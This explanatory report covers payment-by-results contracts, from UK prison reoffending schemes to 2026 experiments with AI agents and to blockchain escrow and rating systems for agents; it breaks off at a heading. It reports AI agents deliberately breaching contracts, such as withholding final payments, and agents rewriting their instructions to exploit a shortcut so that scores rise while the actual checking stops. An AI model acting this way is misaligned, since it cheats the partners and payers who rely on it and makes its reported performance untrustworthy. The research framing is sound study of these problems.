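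The Ministry of Justice's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond HMP Doncaster Payment by Results pilots* (2014) reports that the 936 men in the first group had 1,330 reconvictions, or 142 per 100 men, compared with 155 per 100 in the comparison group. That was about 120 fewer than expected, a reduction of 8.4%. An early payment required about 145 fewer, so the investors got nothing at that stage. The second group's reduction of 9.7% also fell just short. But the combined reduction was 9.0%, which passed the final threshold, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*. The Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Peterborough social impact bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns* reports that the investors got their money back with a return of just over 3% a year.

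The choice of comparison affected payment. In the two years before the scheme, there were 159 reconvictions for every 100 men leaving Peterborough. With that rate as the baseline, the first group's reduction would have been 11%, enough for an early payment.

### Doncaster's past baseline

The ministry did use a past baseline at Doncaster prison, which Serco ran. From October 2011, Serco would lose 10% of its contract payment unless the share of released men reconvicted within a year was at least five percentage points below its 2009 level. It could earn a bonus if the share fell by six points or more.

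| | Troubled Families | Doncaster | Peterborough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who established the result | The councils | The Ministry of Justice | Outside assessors |
| What they compared it with | The same family earlier | The prison's 2009 rate | Similar men from other prisons |
| What they measured | Whether each family met the tests | Share of men reconvicted | Number of reconvictions |
| Result | 98.9% of the quota | 5.7-point fall in the first year | 9.0% fewer |

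Serco passed in the first year, when the share fell from 58.0% to 52.2%, and kept its full fee. But the share had already fallen to 53.4% among men released in the year before the scheme began, so about four-fifths of the drop came before the scheme. The men's average score on the ministry's scale for risk of reoffending, which uses age, sex and criminal history, also fell, from 0.56 in 2009 to 0.53 in the scheme's first year.

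None of this involved gaming, and Serco did not measure its own results. Even with independent measurement, the ministry needed an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme to show what the payment had bought.

### Why a yes-or-no measure rewards giving up

Doncaster's measure also gave Serco less reason to keep helping a man after his first new conviction. Suppose a man leaves prison in January and a court convicts him of theft in March. Without further help, he will probably have two more convictions by the end of the year. Help costing £300 would reduce that to one. A contract that pays £1,000 for each man who stays free of convictions all year would pay nothing for that help, while one that pays £500 for each conviction avoided would pay £500.

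| | Yes-or-no measure | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay from continuing to help | £0 | £500 |
| Cost of the help | £300 | £300 |
| Gain or loss | £300 loss | £200 gain |

Under the yes-or-no contract, the man failed in March, so nothing he does later can change the payment. The contractor does best to spend the £300 on someone who has not yet offended. Under the other contract, each further conviction still affects the payment. The real schemes were less clear-cut, because an avoided conviction earned money at Peterborough only if the whole group reached a threshold.

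The difference matters a great deal with prisoners like these. More than half of the Doncaster men had a new conviction within a year, so Serco would eventually have lost its financial reason to help most of them. A yes-or-no measure also discourages a contractor from starting work with men who are almost certain to reoffend. The men in Peterborough's first group had about 15 previous convictions on average, and for many of them fewer convictions was a more realistic aim than none.

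Doncaster's figures contain a hint of this problem. The share of men who reoffended fell, but the average number of offences per released man rose slightly, from 2.33 to 2.39, so those who did reoffend committed about 14% more offences each. The rise at similar prisons was about 5%. Serco's staff may have given up on men after a first offence. But the same pattern would appear if they had succeeded mainly with occasional offenders, because prolific offenders would then make up a larger share of those who reoffended.

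### What it cost to measure properly

Peterborough's method was slow and needed a lot of expert work. Designing the scheme took the equivalent of one person working full-time for two and a half years, according to *Payment by Results* (Mason, Fullwood and colleagues, 2015). The prison took nearly two years to release enough men for the first group. The assessors then waited a year for any new offences, six months for the courts and several more months for the data and analysis. Social Finance thought investors would accept a wait of about three to four years at most for a first payment. They waited much longer because the government didn't publish the final results until July 2017, about a year late (Webster, 2017).

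Even then, the result was imprecise. Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, reports that when he and a colleague tried to reproduce the first group's 8.4% reduction, they got 2.6%. The difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant. In a later analysis, he estimated the first group's reduction at about 7%, with a confidence interval from a 17% reduction to a 3% increase.

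The result also depended on how the assessors assigned men to the two groups being compared. In the first cohort, they counted a man as a Peterborough prisoner if he left another prison, reoffended and later left Peterborough. This made Peterborough look worse, because it moved some frequent offenders from the comparison group to the Peterborough group. An independent review recommended classifying each man by the first prison he left, and the assessors did so for the second cohort.

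Dorsett tested the effect of this change using only prisons that appeared in both comparison groups. It hardly affected his estimate for the first group, but it raised the second group's reduction from 6.7% to 12.7%. Under the old definition, both groups would have fallen short of 7.5%. The difference between these estimates could be due to chance. They are also not directly comparable with the official ones and did not affect the payment. But they show that payment can depend on a reasonable technical choice when there is a fixed threshold. One safeguard was that the analysts matched the men using data that excluded their later offences, so they could not choose matches to get the result they wanted.

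The method also needs prisons where the service isn't available. Disley and colleagues warned that a national scheme would leave no comparison group, and this problem soon arose when the government extended supervision to all short-sentence prisoners as part of its probation reforms. The government therefore moved Peterborough's third group of men to an ordinary fee, and no one measured their results for payment.

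### The gaming that Peterborough could not rule out

Counting every released man made creaming pointless within the prison, but it did not prevent parking, which an average reduction of 9% would not reveal. A caseworker could also, in principle, have improved the figures by encouraging a man to settle all his cases together, because convictions for several offences on one occasion counted as one reconviction. Disley and colleagues saw a risk that, if such schemes spread, investors might choose prisons where success looked easiest. A comparison group would reduce that risk only if it accounted for what made success easier in those prisons.

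The organisations and investors at Peterborough may also have had little desire to game the measure. The organisations that worked with the men were paid up front, whatever the result, and most of the investors were charities that cared about rehabilitation. Serco was a commercial contractor with its own fee at stake, but it worked under a different measure at a different prison. Comparing the two schemes therefore can't show whether Peterborough's contract would have stopped a contractor determined to game it.

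## AI agents negotiating and performing contracts in experiments

Researchers who give contracts to AI agents can record every payment and delivery, and often the reasoning behind each one, which is far more than the ministry could observe about a caseworker at Doncaster prison. The three experiments most relevant to performance clauses between agents, all from 2026, mostly measure breach, and only one comes close to measuring gaming.

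### A catering contract over 11 weeks

Sajja and colleagues built a test called ContractSim, in which one agent plays a customer who wants regular meals and another plays a caterer. They used three models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents exchange messages in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds and must agree on the price of each dish, the size of each delivery and the amount of each payment. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even weeks. Once it begins, the agents can't talk, renegotiate or claim refunds.

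The caterer's risk varies between versions of the game. In the riskiest, ingredient prices change at random, up to half of an order may never arrive, some of the stock spoils, and only the caterer knows how likely these problems are.

To have something to compare the models with, Sajja and colleagues wrote three baseline programs.

- The complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract. As caterer, it orders enough ingredients to have at least a 95% chance of meeting every term, if that is possible.
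- The exploiter takes advantage of a partner that always complies. In this game it simply pays nothing or delivers nothing.
- The conditional complier acts like the complier until its partner breaches the contract, and then stops paying or delivering.

### No clause for a failed delivery

The models held 162 negotiations and reached agreement in 159. Sajja and colleagues scored each contract by calculating what would happen if two conditional compliers performed it. On average, the two sides had a 90.0% chance of keeping the contract to the end, but only 77.4% of the contracts met the 95% standard. Only 84.9% left both sides at least as well off as no deal, so in about one in seven, an agent signed a contract it should have refused.

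The problems occurred mainly in the two riskiest versions of the game. In the worse of the two, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A basic bargaining program, which opens with a high demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches, tended to reach better contracts than the models did.

None of the final contracts contained a clause for a failed delivery. Sajja and colleagues had looked for three kinds: one that lets the caterer substitute other dishes, one that deducts the price of missing dishes from the next payment, and one that adds missing dishes to the next delivery. The deduction is a performance clause because it makes a payment depend on what arrives. Without it, the agents had agreed to fixed payments on fixed dates.

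The prompts probably encouraged this, since they listed prices, quantities and payments as terms to negotiate but didn't mention remedies. When Sajja and colleagues added a warning about default and a suggestion to consider remedy clauses, the agents included them, but the new contracts were hardly any easier to keep.

### Breach against a partner that complies

Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts themselves and gave them to new agents, so no agent played under a contract it had written. Each agent played against one of the baseline programs. This produced 3,240 games with a model on one side, and games between the baselines brought the total to 4,860. The table gives the share of games in which an agent breached first against a conditional complier.

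| | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 3% |

Despite its 90%, Sol usually paid on time until the last delivery and then withheld the final payment. By then the caterer had delivered everything and had nothing left to withhold. Sol met 83% of its payment obligations while its partner was complying, and it finished an average of $22 ahead of the conditional complier.

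The payment schedule could also give the caterer a reason to stop delivering. Under one contract, the customer pays $180 for five deliveries worth $36 each, with $130 due before the second delivery. That leaves $50 for the other four, whose ingredients cost $64 even at the lowest prices. A caterer that cares only about profit and fears no penalty will take the $130 and stop. Sajja and colleagues describe a game in which Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way. It delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then decided to breach.

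Some breaches were accidents. Sajja and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and classify each first breach. On average, it called 94% of the customers' breaches deliberate but only 56% of the caterers'. When Gemini breached as caterer, it had usually run short of ingredients or cash, or failed to follow its own plan. These labels come from a single pass by one model and exclude 63 of Sol's 162 breaches as customer because Sol left no usable reasoning for them.

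Hard terms probably did not cause most of the breaches. The agents breached about as often when a careful caterer had a 95% chance of keeping the contract as when it had a 55% chance, and clauses that excused a shortfall did not reduce breaches. Difficulty cannot explain the customers' breaches, because the complier kept every contract in that role just by paying what it owed.

### What instructions against breach cost

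Two added instructions worked well at reducing first breaches. One told the agent to avoid breaching first and to plan ahead so that it would not have to. The other told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. With such instructions, agents breached first in 2.8% to 13.1% of games. General advice to plan under uncertainty had no significant effect.

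The agents earned less as a result. With both instructions, customers' results fell towards those of the conditional complier, because most of the models' advantage as customers had come from breach. Caterers did substantially worse than the conditional complier. Keeping contracts doesn't explain their losses, since the conditional complier kept the same contracts and earned more. The models may have bought more spare ingredients than they needed.

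Sajja and colleagues also show when the prospect of further contracts should be enough to prevent breach. If each side would answer a breach by never cooperating again, a party does best to comply as long as

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where δ is the value it puts on the next contract relative to this one, R is what it gets if both comply, T what it gets by breaching against a partner that complies, and P what it gets if neither performs. In the catering game, a customer gets about $344 in money and food if both comply and $200, its untouched budget, if neither does. Sol's average result against the conditional complier was $366. Putting that in for T gives 22/166, or about 13%. So a customer like Sol would lose by withholding the last payment unless it cared very little about the next contract. A cleverer breach would earn more and raise the figure.

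The experiment had no next contract. The agents complied because they were told in the prompt that future deals were at stake, and an agent acting for a real customer might have good reason not to believe such a claim.

### Answering a partner's breach

The models enforced the contract quite well against blatant breach. As caterers facing the exploiter, all three stopped delivering at some point in every game. As customers, Sol stopped paying in every game where the caterer had breached first, Gemini in 99% of those games, and Claude in 89.5%.

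The models differed more in how quickly they responded to nonpayment. As caterer, Sol spent nothing on a customer that never paid, while Gemini lost an average of $11 and Claude nearly $20. A caterer that always complied lost $28, so Claude avoided only about a third of the possible loss.

The exploiter is the easiest partner to catch because it never pays or delivers anything. Sajja and colleagues did not test how the models would respond to a caterer that delivered most of the food, or a customer that stopped paying in the last week. A threat to end the exchange does little to deter a late breach anyway.

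### The loophole that nobody tested

Counting breaches doesn't detect gaming, because a party can game a contract without breaching it. ContractSim also gave the agents little opportunity for gaming. A program counted the dishes, all pizzas were equally good, and the caterer had no hard cases to avoid, so creaming, parking and metric manipulation were impossible.

Even so, the contract with the $180 schedule nearly has a loophole. It lets the customer deduct the price of missing dishes from the next payment, but if that payment is too small, the customer loses the rest of the deduction. The payment after the fourth delivery is $1. If the deduction were the only remedy, a caterer that made its other deliveries in full could skip the fourth, worth $36, and lose only $1 without breaching the contract. A second clause prevents this by adding missing dishes to the next delivery.

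Sajja and colleagues generated contracts with the first clause but not the second. They dropped all of these contracts because some left one side worse off than no deal, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model would find or use such a gap. Even the complier would use it by definition, because it seeks the highest earnings the terms allow. The instruction against breach would not prevent this, since an agent can skip that delivery without "unilaterally violating the contract".

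Breach rates may still help predict gaming, because an agent that breaks a contract for $22 is unlikely to hesitate to exploit one. But a low breach rate doesn't rule gaming out, since an agent trained or told to keep its contracts might game them freely.

### Paying for steps or paying for the goal

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied a contract that pays for a result. Their test, CT-Bench, is a board game for two agents on a grid of 16 squares. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each has two green chips. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. A player scores 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus five for each chip it has left, but scores nothing if it doesn't get there.

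Players can promise to pay for each other's squares, but by default the game doesn't enforce these promises. The six models in the study, which are older than those in ContractSim, broke an average of 32% of their promises when playing against copies of themselves. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three contracts before the game.

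- A coded step contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. A program makes each payment automatically, and a player that lacks the chip it owes scores zero.
- A step contract in ordinary language covers the same kind of deal but leaves it as a conversation. Before each move, a judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the deal covers that square.
- A result contract has each player promise the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal itself. A program transfers the points at the end.

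The judge model also writes up the first and third kinds as a structured record, which both players must accept.

The result contract is the closest thing in these experiments to an outcome-based contract. In one game, a player that needed help promised to pay its partner 18 points if the player reached the goal, and the partner promised nothing in return. If the player needed two chips, both would gain from the partner's help. The partner, which could score 70 alone, would give up chips worth 10 points and receive 18, for a total of 78. The player would score 80 and pay 18, keeping 62 instead of getting nothing.

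Across all the boards, both players reached the goal in 62% of games with the result contract, only slightly more than the 60% without any contract. They did so in 79% of games with the coded step contract and 57% with the step contract in ordinary language.

The effect of the contracts depended on the type of board. On 20 of the 80 boards, each player could finish alone, so contracts could add little. On another 20, each player needed two chips from the other. The coded step contract raised the share of these games in which both finished from 61% to 79%, while the version in ordinary language lowered it to 46%. On the remaining 40 boards, only the red player could finish alone. The coded contract raised the blue player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to red's. On these boards, the players never both scored more without a contract than they could have alone, and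 with the result contract they did so in only 10% of games.

Poor drafting explains part of the failure of the ordinary-language contracts. On boards where the players needed four squares covered between them, both kinds of step contract covered an average of 2.6. The players had to arrange the rest during the game, but with the ordinary-language contract they proposed fewer than half as many further deals as with the other kind. They often reasoned that the contract had already solved the problem.

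The result contract's weakness was clearest when Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other's help. With GPT-4.1 moving first, the two averaged scores of 0 and 8 without a contract, 0 and 4 with the result contract, and 54 and 47 with the coded step contract. Payment for the result gave Qwen a reason to help its partner, but Qwen rarely did. The coded contract removed that choice, as escrow removes a payer's choice to withhold money.

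Players could not fake results in this game because the program had access to the board, but they could receive points for results they had done nothing to produce. This is the same deadweight problem found in the job schemes. On boards where both players could finish alone, the result contract still moved points between them, and the player that opened the negotiation secured about 60% of the points on offer.

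Wyse and colleagues found three errors among the 1,155 moves that the judge model approved under the ordinary-language contract, each time confusing one square with another nearby. That count excludes any moves the judge wrongly refused. The judge had a much easier task than most evaluators, since it only had to match a square on a board to a square in a conversation.

### The effect of telling agents to be selfish

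The caterer's prompt in ContractSim read "your priority is maximizing your profit", and the customer's was similar. The game had no courts, no reputations and no later dealings. With that goal and those rules, withholding the last payment was the customer's best move. Wyse and colleagues went further in CT-Bench, telling each player that it was a selfish agent that cared only about its own score, to discourage overly generous play.

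These choices are reasonable, because people who send an agent to negotiate for them want it to take their side, and some will tell it to maximise profit. But the 16% to 90% range in ContractSim comes from models that were given that instruction and faced no penalty, so it doesn't estimate how often they would breach an ordinary commercial contract.

The same prompt produced a breach rate of 27% in one customer and 90% in another, so the prompt doesn't explain everything either. The setting seems to matter too. Sajja and colleagues rewrote the riskiest catering game as a contract for AI computing services, with the same odds and every sum multiplied by 1,000. Across both roles and all types of partner, Claude's rate of breaching first rose from 32% to 57% and Sol's from 58% to 70%, while Gemini's hardly changed. Either the larger sums or the new story could explain the increases.

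### A check that helps someone else

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested more precisely how agents respond to pay. The experiment adapts an economic model of teams in which effort is costly and hidden, and mostly benefits others. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is secretly dangerous. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a check and giving up a reward for its own work. It can then post a warning.

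In one version, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the team succeeded if the agent checked and failed if it didn't. Success was worth one point in total, the agent's own work was worth 0.35, and the check cost k. An agent that receives a share α of the team's point gains from checking only if

α > 0.35 + k.

If a check costs 0.10, for example, the agent does better to skip the check when its share of the point is less than 45%, even though checking would still be best for the team.

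GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 began to check at almost exactly the predicted share. Averaged over nine costs, their switching points were off by 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030, respectively. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 checked more than half the time at every share and cost. When checking left it worse off, Fable still checked in 98% of cases, and Opus in 46%. Both had correctly identified which option paid better in a separate test. They sometimes explained that they accepted the loss to keep the other agent from a dangerous choice.

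Some of these models neglected unrewarded tasks with great precision, as the multitask argument would predict, but others did unpaid work. So a payer can't assume that agents will neglect whatever the contract fails to reward.

### A perfect score without the work

Another part of Malenfant's experiment is the closest these studies come to gaming. Each model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions to raise its score, gaining points for right choices and losing points for checks. In the original games, the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. Nobody told the agents this, but a model could learn it by reviewing enough past games.

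Muse learned where the danger lay, and its new instructions were to treat the highest-valued option as dangerous and take the next one. Its rate of checking fell from 51% of opportunities to 0.3%, and its teams succeeded every time. Malenfant then froze the instructions and moved the danger.

| Share of games in which the team succeeded | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
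| Highest-valued option always dangerous | 22% | 100% |
| No link between value and danger | 89% | 12.5% |
| Lowest-valued option always dangerous | 100% | 0% |

Opus rewrote its instructions in three separate runs, and all three sets reached 100% in the original games, so a payer who saw only those scores could not have told them apart. One set required a check every time, and Opus kept its perfect score with it when the danger moved. The other two relied on the shortcut and failed just as Muse's had.

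Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the payer wants. If all future cases resemble the original ones, Muse supplied the right answers at a lower cost. If the payer wanted someone to look for the danger, the score rose even though Muse had stopped looking, as can happen when AI agents learn to pass tests without solving the task. However, the agents had no contract with anyone, and nothing suggests they meant to deceive.

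Malenfant also tried a remedy, which trains agents on sets of games that look identical but hide the danger in different places, so that no shortcut can solve them all. It scores each set by its worst game and gives credit for a check only if the team did better than it would have done without one. The assessors at Peterborough had to estimate the same comparison from other prisons, but a program can replay the game without the check and observe the result directly. Across five models, the agents trained this way kept checking wherever the danger was. Muse and Opus completed every stage almost perfectly, but the smaller models often failed to act on the warnings they received.

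## Escrow, evaluators and ratings in open markets of AI agents

Malenfant's training program could replay a game to see whether an agent's check had helped. A payer who hires a stranger's AI agent to translate a product catalogue can't do that, and may never learn who owns the agent. Developers have tried to make such deals safer with two kinds of software on blockchains, public ledgers that can also hold money and run programs. One holds the payment in escrow until an evaluator approves the work, and the other collects ratings of the agents.

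### One job from deposit to payment

In February 2026, the Ethereum blockchain project published ERC-8183, a draft standard for escrow between agents. Each job has a payer, a contractor and a single evaluator. Suppose a shop's agent wants 1,000 product descriptions translated for $100. The job passes through four stages.

- Open. The payer describes the work, names the evaluator and sets an expiry time. It can name the contractor now or choose one later from bids. Until it deposits the money, it can cancel.
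- Funded. The payer moves $100 into the escrow program and can no longer withdraw it at will. The evaluator can still reject the job, which returns the money.
- Submitted. The contractor records a reference to the finished work, such as a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The program never holds the translations themselves.
- Closed. If the evaluator approves, the program pays the contractor, minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects the work, the payer gets the $100 back. If the evaluator does neither before the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund, even though the contractor has submitted its work.

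The standard has no partial payment and no appeal. Each job therefore has a threshold payment, and the evaluator decides whether the contractor has reached the threshold. A contractor that translates 990 of the descriptions well and misses ten gets either the full price or nothing.

### What an approval proves

Before it pays, the program checks that the contractor has submitted something and that the approval came from the evaluator's address. It does not check the translations themselves. The payer picks the evaluator and may pick itself, in which case it can read the work, reject it, and keep the work and the money. The contractor's main protection is that it can see who the evaluator is before it starts. The sample code also lets a payer name the contractor as evaluator, in which case the contractor would declare its own results, as happened in the Troubled Families programme.

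Fees can bias an independent evaluator too. The sample code lets a platform pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only if the evaluator approves the work. At 2%, the evaluator of the $100 translation job would earn $2 by approving it and nothing by rejecting it.

The evaluator can also be a program that tests the work. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SoK* by running the unmodified escrow program on a private test blockchain. The contractor had to compute a document's hash, a task with one right answer.

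| Who could release the money before expiry | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The evaluator, if a program confirmed the answer | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The contractor as well, if a program confirmed the answer | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The automatic test stopped every payment for bad work, but it didn't help contractors whose evaluator never ran it. Once contractors could run the test themselves, they always got paid for good work. Sun and colleagues chose these cases to expose failures, so the proportions are not estimates of how often escrow fails in a real market. Most work also lacks a single right answer that a program can confirm.

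A contractor can lose its fee when the evaluator gives no usable verdict, even if the only fault is formatting. In another experiment, AI models judged 120 answers to users' requests, alone or in small committees. The escrow program settled 1,920 jobs, following every usable verdict, right or wrong. In 232 jobs there was no usable verdict, so the payer got an automatic refund. Some evaluators in these jobs had reached a verdict but put it in the wrong format. When Sun and colleagues accepted these verdicts, 91 of the 232 jobs received a decision, and 67 of those decisions were approvals.

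An outsider also cannot tell afterwards whether an approval was right, because the blockchain may hold the same record for good work and bad. ERC-8183 nevertheless recommends that a completed job count in favour of the contractor's public reputation.

### Ratings on three blockchains

For that reputation, they point to ERC-8004, a registry that opened on Ethereum in January 2026. It gives each agent a lasting number and lets anyone except the agent's registered owner and operators rate it. The design includes a register of independent checks on agents' work, but nobody had put it into service by May.

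In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 155,300 ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most seemed to be placeholders, since only 3% to 15% on each blockchain had a valid registration file that listed a service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
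| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents that keep any rating without flagged reviewers | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Removing flagged reviewers' ratings affects Ethereum least. Most reviewers there were flagged, but they wrote fewer than half the ratings, so most agents keep at least one. On Base, nearly seven in eight rated agents lose all their ratings.

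A reviewer pays only the transaction fee, about a quarter of a cent on Base. For ratings on a 100-point scale, one more perfect score would raise the median agent to 90 or above on all three blockchains. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received only $0.70 in total, but this was still 259 times the cost of a rating.

Even honest ratings would be hard to use, because reviewers can enter almost any number under any label. Some gave marks out of 100, some recorded whether a service had responded, and others entered an agent's revenue in dollars, so an average across these labels is meaningless.

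There is also little evidence that the reviewers were customers. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment that agents there normally use. In a separate sample from Ethereum, Sun and colleagues could read the documents behind 219 ratings. Two contained a payment reference in the expected form, and none identified a job.

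### How far a flag is proof

A new blockchain address usually needs money for transaction fees before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked up who first sent money to each reviewer's address, then who first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source, even when the reviewers were on different blockchains.

A common source of funds suggests that wallets have the same owner but doesn't prove it. A company that opens wallets for its customers is the first funder of all of them, and many unrelated people buy their first coins from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns when they explain their method. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they write that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior" (a Sybil is one person posing as many).

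Some cases are much stronger because the reviewers behaved in ways that independent customers would be unlikely to. On BNB Smart Chain, one address had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. That is about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of them were exactly 70.

The funding rule can also miss groups, because it leaves out reviewers who got their first money through a program. Xiong and colleagues traced 80 such reviewers on Base to a single operator. Each gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the addresses made no further transactions.

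The effect of coordinated ratings on agents' scores varied by blockchain. Among Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowers the median score by 11 points, as one would expect if someone had been inflating it. Removing them raises scores by about nine points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changes them on Base. Flagged reviewers on Base also rated thousands of agents that had no registration file, which looks more like an automated sweep than a campaign to win business for particular agents.

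Xiong and colleagues did not test whether anyone lost money by trusting the ratings. The shares of flagged reviewers may also have changed since May, because the market has grown. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agents registered on blockchains by October.

### When a reputation is worth cashing in

Even if every rating were honest, an agent would behave well only if it had something to lose. An owner whose agent gets a bad reputation can register another one for the price of a transaction. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model such an agent. A better score and a longer record bring it more business. In each period it can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or take what they have entrusted to it and start again from a weaker position.

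If an honest agent's business stays constant, cheating pays when

θv + βN − K > fv / (1 − β),

where v is the value customers entrust to the agent in each period, θ is the share it can steal, f is its fee rate, and β is the value of a dollar next period relative to a dollar now. N is the value of the new identity and K the cost of setting it up. The right-hand side is the value of all the fees the agent would earn by staying honest.

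For example, suppose customers entrust $1,000 a month to an agent that charges 6% and could steal 70%, and β is 0.95. Honest work is worth $60 ÷ 0.05 = $1,200 and theft brings in $700, so an agent that could never come back would stay honest. Now suppose the agent can return under a new identity that is worth $600 and costs $50 to set up. Cheating then brings in $700 + 0.95 × $600 − $50 = $1,220, slightly more than honest work.

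A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting. Every extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to what this agent can steal. It adds $1.20 to the value of the future fees the agent keeps by staying honest if β, the weight it puts on future income, is 0.95, but only 60 cents if β is 0.9. At the lower β, the agent becomes more tempted to cheat as its reputation improves, so a payer can't assume that the agent with the best record is the safest.

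In the model, forcing a cheat to start again with a new identity usually deters more cheating than making it keep its old, damaged one, because it loses its long record as well as its good score. New identities weaken reputation as a deterrent when they quickly become valuable. Payers could prevent this by giving little business to agents with short records, but that would also hurt honest newcomers. If payers trust ratings that cost a quarter of a cent, a cheat can rebuild its record almost at once.

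Gatta and colleagues tested the model only in simulations, not on market data. The model also describes an agent that steals from its customers, a breach they would probably notice. A contractor that does just enough to satisfy the evaluator may keep its good reputation, so reputation is likely to deter gaming less than it deters theft.

### Bonds, checked payments and limits on losses

A contractor has more to lose if it must post a bond, which is money it forfeits if the work fails. Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, an experimental proposal for contracts between agents, gives a rule for the size of the bond:

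B ≥ P(1 − q)/q + E,

where B is the bond, P the price, q the chance that someone catches and proves cheating in time, and E any money the contractor receives before the verdict. A contractor that skips the work saves whatever the work would have cost, which is presumably no more than the price. If someone catches it, it loses the bond and the part of the price still in escrow. The bond has to be large enough for the expected loss to outweigh the saving.

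| Chance of catching and proving cheating | Bond needed for a $100 job, with nothing paid early |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0 |
| 95% | about $5 |
| 91% | about $10 |
| 50% | $100 |
| 25% | $300 |

A bond of 10% of the price, which Sharma calls the conventional figure, is therefore enough only if the payer catches more than nine in ten cheats. Checking can cost about as much as the job itself, far more than a 10% bond could repay, so Sharma's contracts set aside a separate fund for it. When work fails a check, the payer first recovers any money still in escrow. The fund then repays whoever proved the failure, and the bond compensates the payer for money already released. The bond also pays a reward to whoever proved the failure, and by default anything left goes to an outsider, so that the payer cannot profit from a false complaint.

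Sharma also deals with one form of gaming directly. If a contract requires only that 99% of the rows a contractor returns are correct, the contractor can pass by returning one correct row out of a million. American training agencies could similarly raise their averages by training fewer people. Sharma's rules require the contract to also measure completeness against the original data.

Bonds make each job less profitable even when everyone is honest, because the contractor cannot use the money elsewhere. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an honest agent responds by putting less effort into its work, so they recommend a bond no larger than deterrence requires.

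An evaluator could also post a bond, but Sun and colleagues point out that this deters false approvals only if someone can later prove them false. That is difficult when the quality of the work is a matter of opinion. Evaluators who risk money by approving bad work but not by rejecting good work also have a reason to reject anything doubtful. A contractor's bond gives the payer little protection if the contractor and the evaluator collude.

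Xiong and colleagues propose that the registry accept only ratings tied to a verified payment or task. Reviewers can already attach a proof of payment, but the registry does not check it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such a proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Checking the proofs would require better records. One escrow system on Base received all its payments in a shared account without job numbers, so Xiong and colleagues could not match them to registered agents. Even a verified payment would not show that the reviewer was honest or the work was good. Xiong and colleagues also suggest using medians instead of averages and limiting each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

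Zhang and colleagues try to limit the damage from dishonest agents without having to identify them. In their system, trust between agents has a dollar limit, and a payment to a stranger must pass through a chain of agents with enough unused trust between them. If only two honest agents trust a dishonest owner's agents, each for up to $10 in total, honest payers can have at most $20 at risk with that owner, however many identities it creates. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving an ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

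The system depends on a founding group of honest agents, and a newcomer that wants to sell its services has to pay for its first link to one of them. The system also relies on the payer's review. A bad review permanently uses up the trust behind a payment, while a good or neutral one frees that trust for the next payment. A contractor whose gamed work satisfies its payers could therefore keep collecting payments without ever using up its limit.

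## AI agents billed per resolved case or graded by tests

Companies that sell AI agents for customer service have a simpler arrangement than blockchain escrow, because they define success in their own terms of sale and use their own software to check whether it happened. A shop might pay 99 cents each time an agent settles a customer's question. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of firms building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18% six months earlier.

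The shop is the payer and the vendor is the contractor. The shop's customer knows best whether the agent helped, but often leaves without saying.

### What counts as resolved

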